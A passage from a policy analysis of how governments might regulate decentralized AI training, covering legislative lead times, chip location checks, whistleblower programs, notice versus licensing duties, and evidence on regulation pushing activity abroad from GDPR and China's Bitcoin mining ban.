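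Even after a law is signed, its requirements can take a while to take effect. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but its independent audits of large developers do not start until 2028, according to a July 2026 report by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Agencies can act without a new statute, but this is not necessarily faster. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports on large training runs and computing clusters. The department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024, almost 11 months later, and had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the proposal.

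Biden's order would have missed volunteer networks anyway. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it counted a cluster only if its machines could together perform more than 10^20 operations per second and were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. That network speed is more than 1,600 times the typical home upload speed in Epoch AI's example.

Lawsuits could lengthen these timetables. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The best-known decentralized projects have released open-weight models.

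### An order needs someone to obey it

Emergency powers are much quicker. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a government directive to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

The speed had a drawback. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the concern was a narrow method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, which had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. This is the affected company's account, but the government did reverse course. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports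 that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

The government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus. The article argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get similar abilities elsewhere. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that in October the administration still had not published its framework for reviewing advanced models, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

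The directive worked because one company ran the models on computers it controlled. A network with no operator has nobody to receive such a directive. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers lose control of a model, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

For a training run, those chokepoints would be the companies the network depends on, such as Cloudflare for Covenant-72B, or the cloud companies that rent chips to participants. Orders to these companies will achieve less as networks stop relying on central storage and spread across more countries.

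The United States has used emergency powers against software that nobody controls. In August 2022, the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service for hiding where cryptocurrency comes from, which ran as programs on the Ethereum network. Its use fell, but the programs kept running because nobody could switch them off. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the sanctions law did not cover the programs because nobody could own or control them, so they were not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

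Such sanctions would probably disrupt a training run more than they disrupted Tornado Cash, because a run needs many expensive machines working together for weeks. Covenant-72B averaged fewer than 17 participants at a time, so scaring off a handful could have stalled it. Sanctions will be less effective if networks attract thousands of contributors.

### Chips already in use

The simplest hardware measure, checking a chip's location, could be quick to introduce. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain secure hardware that could support this, and manufacturers could add the check through a software update. The think tank IAPS estimates that this might take as little as six months, according to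 Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The trusted servers would cost roughly $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

Congress has taken longer than the engineers would need. Eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it ten months later, a week after prosecutors charged a cofounder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

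Rehman found that by then the first deadline had slipped from 180 days after enactment to a year. If the bill became law in December 2026, exporters might not have to include basic checks until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take until about 2030, and the committee's version makes them optional. Officials could act before these deadlines.

The government has a reason not to rush. The Georgetown research center CSET concluded in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) that location checks are affordable but have significant weaknesses. It recommends that companies try several methods before the government requires any particular one.

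Ways to control what a chip does would take far longer to put in place than ways to locate it. One proposal would slow a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its license expired, and another would have the chip count its own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

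Much of that time is spent waiting for old chips to leave service, and people disagree about how long they last. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a useful life of one to three years, citing a Google architect who thinks heavy use wears chips out within three years. Cloud companies seem to keep them longer. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020, and Google says it runs its own eight-year-old chips at full capacity, according to the software engineer Sean Goedecke. Microsoft's retirement notices, quoted in Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation*, imply a life of seven to nine years for several older Nvidia chips.

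Longer estimates of chip lifespan are safer for a regulator to use, because a chip that is unprofitable for a leading company can still be useful to someone else. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) say that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and that companies still want old chips for running models. That demand keeps prices up, which makes it harder for volunteers to buy the chips.

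A decentralized training network would not need many chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take about 2,300 B200 chips at Covenant-72B's efficiency, or roughly 5,300 H100-equivalents. If nine-tenths of the world's late-2025 stock of AI chips wore out before trackable chips became standard, the rest could still support almost 300 such runs at once.

By waiting, governments could also lose their influence over new chips. They can demand special features because very few companies make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this concentration may not last, partly because China is investing heavily in its own factories, and that the opportunity could disappear in about the time it takes to develop the features.

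### When a government has to start

These lead times determine how small decentralized runs must still be when a government begins work. Let D be the computation at which a run becomes dangerous, g the yearly growth of the largest decentralized run, and L the lead time in years. The largest run at that point can be no bigger than:

S = D / g^L

The table assumes fivefold growth and uses 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as examples of D, since nobody knows the true level.

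| Measure | Lead time | Latest starting size if 10^25 is dangerous | Latest starting size if 10^26 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law, on California's timetable | 1.9 years | 4.7 × 10^23 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Location checks, if the Chip Security Act passes in December 2026 | 2.6 years | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| EU law, from proposal to duties | 4.3 years | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Operation counters in chips | 5.5–8 years | 1.4 × 10^21 or less | 1.4 × 10^22 or less |

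Covenant-72B, which appeared in March 2026, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If training runs become dangerous at 10^25 FLOP, work on a law should already have begun by then, even if it could pass as quickly as California's. If they become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, a state legislature can wait until runs are about ten times larger than Covenant-72B's, but it is already too late to start on a law that would take as long as the EU's or to begin building counters into chips.

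If growth slowed to threefold a year, a state could wait for a run of 1.2 × 10^24 before starting on a law aimed at 10^25. A legislature can also shorten the lead time by passing a law early and delaying the date it takes effect, so that only the last steps remain when a warning sign appears.

### What a government can undo

The strongest reason to regulate early is that regulators cannot recall a model once it has been published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also emphasizes this point.

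Rules and agencies can also be hard to remove. Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office, but many of the rules it had called for stayed in place until agencies could rescind them one by one (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The government had set up an AI Safety Institute just after Biden signed the order. The new administration kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

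Repealing a rule does not restore everything it stopped. A volunteer project that disbands may never regroup, and researchers who change fields may not return. A ban would also leave officials with less evidence about how decentralized networks behave, so they might never learn that the ban was unnecessary.

These losses make a bad rule harder to undo than it first appears. Releasing a dangerous model is still much harder to undo, because most of the harm from a bad rule stops when a legislature repeals it.

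### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads and could not have foreseen how thoroughly cars would reshape cities.

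The AI Act illustrates the first half of this dilemma. Its threshold is based on the assumption that developers make models more capable mainly by using more computation in pretraining. By January 2025, seven months before the duties began, Caputo was warning that companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason for longer before they answer. He also thought the Act's focus on "models" was starting to look dated as companies built systems and agents around them. He concluded that rules need to be specific to mean anything, but that too much detail can become a trap.

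A rule on decentralized training written today could become just as outdated. It might assume that every participant holds a full copy of the model, but Pluralis Research is building networks in which no participant has one. Or it might cover only data-center chips, though most machines in the Pluralis-8B run used consumer chips.

But officials know more about this technology than the royal commission knew about cars. Volunteer networks are far behind the leading companies, so most dangerous abilities should appear first in a company's model, where officials can study them. Officials are much less certain how large the networks will grow and who will run them.

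The second half of the dilemma is more severe for decentralized training than for most technologies. If developers build networks that need no organizers or central services, governments may be unable to control them at all, whereas a government can still redesign roads and engines long after people have bought cars.

### Expiry dates and reviews

Collingridge advised favoring decisions whose mistakes are easy to notice and correct. Legislators can build this into early rules in several ways, which have had mixed results.

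A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. This forced Congress to review the powers, but it made 14 of them permanent in early 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020 after repeated extensions.

Sunset clauses can also end useful rules by accident. The federal program that protected high-risk chemical plants against terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not extend it in time, and inspectors lost their authority to visit the plants.

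A review date is gentler, since the rule stays in force while officials reconsider it. California's yearly review of SB 53 is too new to judge. The officials who carry it out can recommend changes, but only the legislature can enact them.

The European Commission has a stronger tool, the power to change the AI Act's compute threshold by itself. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months, which could cut years from the usual timetable. Yet by late July 2026 the Commission had not moved the threshold. The Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites researchers who want to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, but it cannot create new duties for a network that has no provider to carry them out.

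Expiry dates suit restrictions better than reporting duties. If a restriction lapses by mistake, officials who still receive reports can judge whether to restore it. If the reporting lapses and takes another 23 months to restore, training runs growing fivefold a year would be more than 20 times larger by the time officials could see them again.

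## Which measures are proportionate at today's scale

A long lead time justifies starting early on a measure only if its benefits outweigh its burdens. Volunteer networks currently add almost no danger beyond that of the models people can already download, so a rule that affects only these networks can prevent very little harm. The best candidates for early adoption are measures that would be worth having even if decentralized training never grew.

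A hypothetical volunteer run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly larger than Covenant-72B's, gives a scale for judging the burdens. If 17 participants each contributed eight B200 chips, the run would take about 12 weeks at Covenant-72B's speed. At $50 an hour for eight chips, it would cost each participant about $100,000, or $1.7 million in total.

Researchers have designed many methods of checking compliance for much bigger projects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six:

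- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a data center's power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- the work of intelligence agencies

Each of these "layers" could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a government that used several would have backups. The layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but those that rely on hardware will probably not be dependable until researchers make substantial progress.

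Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller ones. The imagined run, with 136 chips, falls outside that scope. Sensors make sense in a data center but not in hundreds of homes, and a volunteer network may have no staff to interview. Whistleblower programs are the easiest of the six measures to adapt.

Rahman rated six measures for countering hidden training runs, recommending four and rejecting two. The burden ratings cover only people who are not taking part in distributed training. Proportionality also depends on the burden on harmless volunteers, so some burdens are heavier than Rahman's ratings indicate. The table also includes two measures that Rahman did not rate.

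| Measure | Rahman's burden rating | Rahman's advice | Help with volunteer networks today | Worth having anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs | Very low | Adopt | Slight | Yes |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Not rated | None | Slight | Yes, for large customers |
| Chip registry with location checks | Low | Adopt | Slight | Yes, for data-center chips |
| Registration of small clusters | Low | Adopt | Some | Doubtful |
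| Short-notice inspections | Low | Adopt | Hardly any | Only at large sites |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Medium | Reject | Hardly any | No |
| Limits on bandwidth | Extreme | Reject | Would slow them, and everyone else | No |
| Ban on open training networks | Not rated | None | Would stop most of them, with little gain in safety | No |

### Rewarding and protecting whistleblowers

A whistleblower program pays insiders who report violations and protects them from retaliation. It places almost no burden on law-abiding people. Baker and colleagues consider such programs relatively simple and ready to use, though how well they work depends on how many people share a secret and how loyal those people are. They mean narrow programs in which staff report to officials, not to the public.

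A whistleblower program would reveal little about today's volunteer networks, because they already publish what they do. It would be more useful against a company that hid a large training run across many sites, because the company would need many people to install and maintain the machines, who could report it. The program could also expose chip smuggling or false statements about safety, so it would be worth having even if volunteer networks did not exist.

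In the United States, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a whistleblower program at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. A person whose information led to a fine of more than $1 million would receive 10–30% of the money collected, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Foreigners would also be eligible.

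The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026. A House committee had already approved its own version by 43 votes to 1, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The bill was pending in the House in June, according to the law firm page *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), and it does not appear to have had a floor vote there since. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

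The bill covers only export violations. Rahman recommends a similar program for unauthorized training runs, but federal law does not require anyone to get authorization. Legislators could now protect people who report safety problems, and add rewards once there are rules enforced by fines. Protection would also have to extend beyond employees, because a volunteer has no employer but could lose a deposit or unpaid earnings for speaking out.

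### Asking cloud companies to know their customers

Banks check their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar duty for cloud companies. They would identify anyone renting more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, report suspicious activity, and refuse to rent large amounts to customers they could not identify. Regulators would inspect the records.

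*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains how a company could measure each customer's use:

computation = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed used × seconds of use × number of chips

The company would add up the customer's jobs, compare the total with the hours it had billed, and report to BIS or an approved auditor twice a year.

In the imagined run, these reports would list each participant who rented chips as using about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss all 17. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover any other customer that spent about $100,000 on the same chips and used them about as efficiently. Even then, no one could see that 17 customers were training the same model unless the companies shared information. Participants who owned their chips would not appear at all.

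Privacy is another difficulty. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a 2024 objection that customer checks conflict with privacy rules.

 

Totals of computation reveal much less than the contents of a customer's files, but officials could still learn from them which firms were working on large projects. A high threshold would exempt most customers. Checks on large customers are justified even though they would do nothing about volunteer networks for now, because they could show whether a company under export restrictions was renting chips it is not allowed to buy.

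### A registry of advanced chips

Under a registry, owners would report when they bought, transferred or scrapped an advanced chip. Rahman recommends combining this with location checks and rates the burden low. That is plausible for data-center chips, which businesses buy in bulk and already track as assets, but not for consumer chips, which millions of people use to play video games.

A registry would show who owned chips but not how they used them. A startup training its own model on eight B200s would have the same entry as one lending them to a volunteer network. The totals would still help officials estimate how much computing power small owners could pool, a figure that Kryś and colleagues said the debate needed.

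The registry would be useful in any case because it would also help investigators trace smuggled or stolen chips. But the government would have to guard it closely. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

The closest American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported chips. In July, Senator Banks's office listed it as one of three bills headed for the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defense bill. Congress has not yet passed the package.

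### Small clusters and inspections

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman would also count memory and require registration above 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman rates the burden low because ordinary research workstations with four to eight chips fall below this limit.

Newer chips make that less true. A server with eight B200s has more than 1,400 gigabytes of memory and the computing power of about 18 H100s, so it exceeds both limits. Each participant in the imagined run would have to register, as would any university laboratory with the same machine. A typical participant in Pluralis-8B has one or two consumer chips and would not have to register.

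Registration would therefore reveal some of today's volunteers, but it fails the necessity test because officials would learn more about the run from one notice by the organizer than from 17 registrations. A higher limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents would miss the volunteers but be easier to justify for general oversight. That much hardware costs about $31 million at Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, so few universities and hardly any hobbyists would have to register.

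Short-notice inspections let officials check whether an owner's declarations are true. Rahman rates their burden as low and cites American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear sites as a precedent. The New START treaty allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year.

Today's volunteers in decentralized training are not breaking any rule that inspectors could enforce. Some keep their machines at home, where American officials generally need a warrant even for a routine inspection, under the Supreme Court's 1967 decision in *Camara v. Municipal Court*. Inspecting a large commercial data center is much less intrusive and could help enforce the laws that already apply to frontier companies. A legislature could authorize inspections of those data centers without extending them to volunteers.

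### Monitoring traffic, limiting bandwidth and banning networks

Rahman judges monitoring of internet traffic too weak to recommend and rates its burden as medium. Internet providers would have to examine millions of customers' traffic patterns to look for a few hundred people, most of whom belong to publicly announced projects. That fails the suitability test, and it would be a poor use of surveillance even if volunteer networks were larger. Kryś and colleagues suggest a narrower approach in which cloud companies look for signs of a split training run in their own customers' traffic.

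Bandwidth limits are the only measure Rahman rates as an extreme burden. To slow training appreciably, a government would have to cut home internet speeds far below present levels. This would slow the internet for everyone who works, studies or watches films online in order to restrict a handful of projects. No plausible benefit at today's scale could justify that.

A ban on open training networks would have a better chance of working now than later, because the main projects have known organizers. But the only models it would prevent at present are comparable to ones that companies gave away years ago, and it would also stop legitimate research. The ban would be hard to define, because hospitals training a model together on private records use some of the same methods. A ban therefore fails the balance test, and it also fails the necessity test as long as a simple notice can give officials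 the information they need.

### A notice or a license

No law in force requires anyone to notify a government before starting a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The United States has no federal reporting duty for training runs, and state laws apply only from 10^26 FLOP. The EU AI Act requires notification at 10^25. The Act's lighter duties would cover the finished model if someone offered it in Europe, but free and open-source models of this size are exempt from most of the documentation.

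Suppose a government required notice of training runs at or above 10^23 FLOP. Before training began, the organizer would submit a short form stating a contact person, the planned computation, the type of hardware, and whether strangers could join. A second form would report the final size and whether anyone had published the model.

The alternative is a license like the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty, which would cover this run because it falls between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The table assumes that the forms take a week of work at $100 an hour and that a license takes 90 days to obtain:

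| | Notice duty | License |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The organizer submits a form | The organizer discloses code and data and waits for permission |
| Direct cost | About $4,000 | Up to $1.8 million to keep rented chips reserved, plus legal and inspection costs |
| New participants | Join freely | May need officials' approval |
| During training | The organizer answers questions | Inspectors monitor the chips |
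| Officials' power over the run | None beyond penalties for not filing | They can refuse permission or stop it |

The forms would add about 0.2% to the cost of the run. Keeping the chips reserved during a license review could more than double that cost. Most participants would probably leave rather than wait, and the organizer would have to find replacements.

A license would also be hard to apply to an open network. Machines joined the Pluralis-8B run 669 times in 40 days. If officials had needed to give approval each time, they would have made almost 17 decisions a day for a model far less capable than many free ones. Moving all the chips into a monitored facility would avoid this problem, but the training would no longer be decentralized.

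The license would give officials more control, but at this scale they would have almost nothing dangerous to stop. Checking the amount of computation also would not show that a model was safe. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying compliance with a technical rule is a different task from working out whether the rule reduces the risk.

The case for a notice duty is stronger, though not overwhelming. An organizer who wanted to hide would not file, and officials can already learn about most projects from their published papers. With a notice duty, though, officials would learn about projects before training started, and would still learn about them if projects stopped publishing. Of the five runs since late 2024 described earlier, only Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B were above 10^23 FLOP, so the duty would have produced two initial notices. If decentralized training never grew, the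 duty would have wasted very little time.

### Who files when no one is in charge

If regulators require notice of a training run, someone must be responsible for giving it. Kryś and colleagues describe two kinds of centralization that regulators could use to identify that party. A single server may combine the participants' updates, or an organization may assign work and manage the machines. Covenant AI ran the Covenant-72B project and published the model, so it would be the obvious party to file for a run like that.

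If a network had no organizer, regulation could apply to whoever operated a service the training run depended on, such as the validator that chose Covenant-72B's updates. Regulating people who only wrote the software would be a poor choice, because they might not know who was using it or for what.

Holding large participants responsible works only for small networks. In a network of 17 equal participants, each supplies about 6% of the computing power. A duty on anyone supplying more than 5% would apply to all of them, while one starting at 10% would apply to none. In a network of 330 similar machines, each supplies about 0.3%, so neither rule would apply to anyone.

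Courts can sometimes hold a group liable even if it has no managers. In 2022, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO, a group whose members voted on how to run a cryptocurrency trading program. A federal judge let the agency deliver the legal papers through the group's online chat box and forum. Nobody appeared to defend the group, and in June 2023 the judge imposed a penalty of $643,542. However, a penalty after the event does not give officials someone to contact during a training run.

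A better rule would require someone to name a contact for each training run above the threshold before it started. One filing would cover all participants, and people contributing a single consumer chip would never have to file. The contact would have to answer questions but would not need control of the network, so even a permissionless project could comply. If nobody volunteered, participants with data-center chips who knew the run was above the threshold would share responsibility for the missing filing. The main projects still have organizers, so legislators can consult them when writing the rule.

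## Whether early rules would entrench large companies or push training abroad

Critics of early rules predict that compliance costs would drive out small developers and leave the market to the largest companies. They also predict that developers would move to countries with looser laws. Either could happen without the other, because a rule can ruin small projects without anyone moving, and a project that moves abroad can still compete with the large companies.

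### How fixed costs weigh on small projects

Some compliance costs grow with the size of a training run, but others are roughly fixed. A lawyer, for example, charges about as much to write a safety plan for a small model as for a large one. The table compares two fixed costs with the price of computation, which Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. The fixed costs are $4,000 for a notice to a regulator and $400,000 for a hypothetical compliance program with a written plan, legal advice and an outside audit.

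| Size of run | Cost of computation | Notice, as a share of that cost | Compliance program, as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $70,000 | 5.7% | 571% |
| 10^24 FLOP | $700,000 | 0.6% | 57% |
| 10^25 FLOP | $7 million | 0.06% | 5.7% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $70 million | 0.006% | 0.6% |

A volunteer network usually pays more for its computation, so compliance adds a smaller percentage to a larger total bill. The compliance program would add 24% to the cost of a run like Covenant-72B that costs its participants $1.7 million. It would also use about 5% of all the money Pluralis Research had raised by mid-2025.

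Licensing delays similarly hurt a network with only one project more than a large company, which can put its chips and staff to work on another model while it waits.

Costs can also stop projects before they start. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) models a developer who launches a product only if its expected revenue exceeds its development cost. A new law raises the cost and may lower the revenue. Developers planning new products can drop them as soon as they hear about the law. Owners of existing products already know what those products earn, so they can wait until the law takes effect before deciding whether to comply or quit.

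Suppose a new kind of training network costs $1 million to develop and has a 10% chance of being worth $12 million, but is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is $1.2 million, so it is worth trying. If compliance raises the cost to $1.4 million, a developer who goes by expected value will drop the idea. If ten such developers drop their projects, the public loses one successful network on average, and nobody will know which project would have succeeded.

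### Evidence from the EU's data protection law

The best-studied example of these effects in the technology industry is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits how companies may use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. It covers both small and large companies, including foreign ones that serve people in the EU.

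In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, audience measurement and similar services. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors. About three-quarters of the drop happened within two days of the law taking effect, which makes other explanations unlikely.

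Large vendors lost less business than small ones. Johnson and colleagues measured the change in market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares in percent. Ten companies of equal size give an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. In the first week, the index for all web vendors rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's in 98.9% of cases. But concentration fell slightly among vendors not owned by Google or Facebook.

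By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels. Advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues are less confident about the later months than about the first week, because the industry was changing quickly and they had no good comparison group. Regulators issued hardly any fines that year, so some websites may have gone back to their old vendors because they saw little risk.

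Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, but they accounted for only about 3% of usage. The drop in new apps, which was 47%, probably mattered more, since the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a given time fell by 40%. They estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

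The evidence on disappearing apps is weak. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had announced a purge of outdated apps in December 2017, and that its store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar drop in its total. Janßen and colleagues also found that 42% of apps from EU developers left within a year, compared with 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. They take this as a sign of the law's worldwide reach, but removals by Google would also explain it.

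The evidence on new apps is stronger, because their number also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge didn't touch. The decline began before the law took effect. That fits the prediction that developers react in advance, but something else could have caused the decline in both stores.

### From apps to training networks

In the vendor study, the customers were websites, and they preferred well-known vendors, perhaps because these offered a better product or seemed less likely to cause legal trouble. A training network similarly depends on cloud companies, storage providers and owners of data-center chips. If a law made these businesses liable for a network's violations, they might refuse to work with small, unfamiliar projects, even if the projects themselves had few duties.

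The app study is relevant because nobody knows which method of decentralized training will work best, so a project that looks minor today could become important. But its percentages do not apply to decentralized training, because only a handful of teams have completed a large decentralized run, while developers launched about 200,000 apps a quarter in each store before the law. If two of those teams gave up, the field would change a great deal, and no statistical method could show whether a law was the cause.

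Losing these teams would hardly change the current AI market. In a hypothetical market where five large companies hold 19.9% each and a volunteer network holds 0.5%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is 1,980. If the network closes and the companies divide its share equally, the index rises by 1%, to 2,000. The main loss would be a possible future competitor, whose value depends on whether volunteer networks can ever catch up. Their growth since INTELLECT-1 gives little reason to expect this soon. The large companies also owe their lead mainly to money, chips and research, which they would have even without regulation.

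### Exempting small developers

The usual reply to fears of entrenchment is that a law can exempt small developers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that a high compute threshold already does this, because small developers cannot afford training runs above it. New York's RAISE Act adds a revenue test. From January 1, 2027, it will require large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. None of the decentralized training startups has annual revenue close to that amount.

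Both kinds of exemption have weaknesses. A fixed compute threshold reaches smaller and smaller developers as chips get cheaper. If the price of computation fell by 30% a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $12 million after five years instead of $70 million. Later versions of California's SB 1047 addressed this by also requiring that a new model cost more than $100 million to train, as Hyperdimensional explains. The smallest run covered by the law would then have grown as prices fell, reaching about 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP after five years in this example. A cost test therefore protects small developers, but it does so by exempting more powerful models, which are no safer for having been trained on cheaper chips.

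A law that relied only on a revenue test could exempt the networks that regulators would find hardest to control, because a volunteer network may have no revenue, however large its model. California's SB 53 partly avoids this problem, because its lighter duties apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, whatever its revenue.

### Rules that reach small developers first

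A rule aimed at decentralized training would have the opposite effect from these exemptions. Suppose a government required a license for any training run on computers that belong to several owners and communicate over the internet. The rule would cover Pluralis-8B but not Open Athena's conventional Marin run, which was to use almost 100 times as much computation. It also would not cover a leading AI company that linked its own data centers with the same low-communication methods. Small teams would need licenses, while large companies could keep using techniques that those teams had helped to develop.

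The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also end decentralized training at its present scale, but it would not favor large companies, because it would prohibit their biggest runs as well. Entrenchment depends on how a rule treats competitors of different sizes, so even a very strict rule can leave large companies worse off.

A special rule for decentralized training does little to entrench large companies if it costs as little as naming a contact.

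### Who has asked for what

People who fear entrenchment often suspect large AI companies of asking for rules that would hurt their competitors. The public record is mixed. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, though he said regulation should not slow startups or open-source projects. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have applied mainly to companies like them. Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53.

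In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning that it was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The law exempts those companies from its heaviest duties, but not from all of them.

Opponents of regulation have commercial interests too. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, arguing that it would harm startups and open-source AI. The firm had led a $43 million investment in Gensyn, a startup that builds technology for decentralized training. All these disputes concerned large models in general, so they are weak evidence of who would support a rule on volunteer networks.

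### Three meanings of moving abroad

The claim that regulation pushes training abroad can mean three things. People may move the hardware, for example by shipping chips to a foreign data center. They may move the legal entity, which may only require registering a company elsewhere while the staff and computers stay where they are. Or they may stay and hide from officials, in which case nothing crosses a border.

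If the hardware leaves, a country loses the activity and some power to control it. If only the company leaves, the country still has the hardware, but its regulators may have no one to contact. If participants hide their activity, the country still faces the risk but loses information about it. Bitcoin mining provides evidence on hardware leaving and participants hiding, because miners also use specialized computers that they can connect from almost anywhere.

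### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Until 2021, China had more Bitcoin mining than any other country. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, so the industry was already shifting before the government banned mining that June. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collected these figures from four mining pools (groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the earnings), which represented about 37% of the network's computing power. Many miners were also used to moving, because they took their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan every year for the rainy season, when hydropower was cheap.

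After the ban, China's reported share of Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021. It was back at 22% in September and stood at 21% in January 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The center doubts that miners could have built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks it more likely that many had kept mining through foreign proxy servers, which make a computer appear to be in another country. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* also describes miners hiding their activity until they felt safe.

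The pools use miners' internet connections to infer their locations, so proxies can distort any country's figure. Germany and Ireland, for example, had noticeable shares although the center knew of no significant mining in either. China's zero for July and August is therefore almost certainly wrong, and its later figures are uncertain too.

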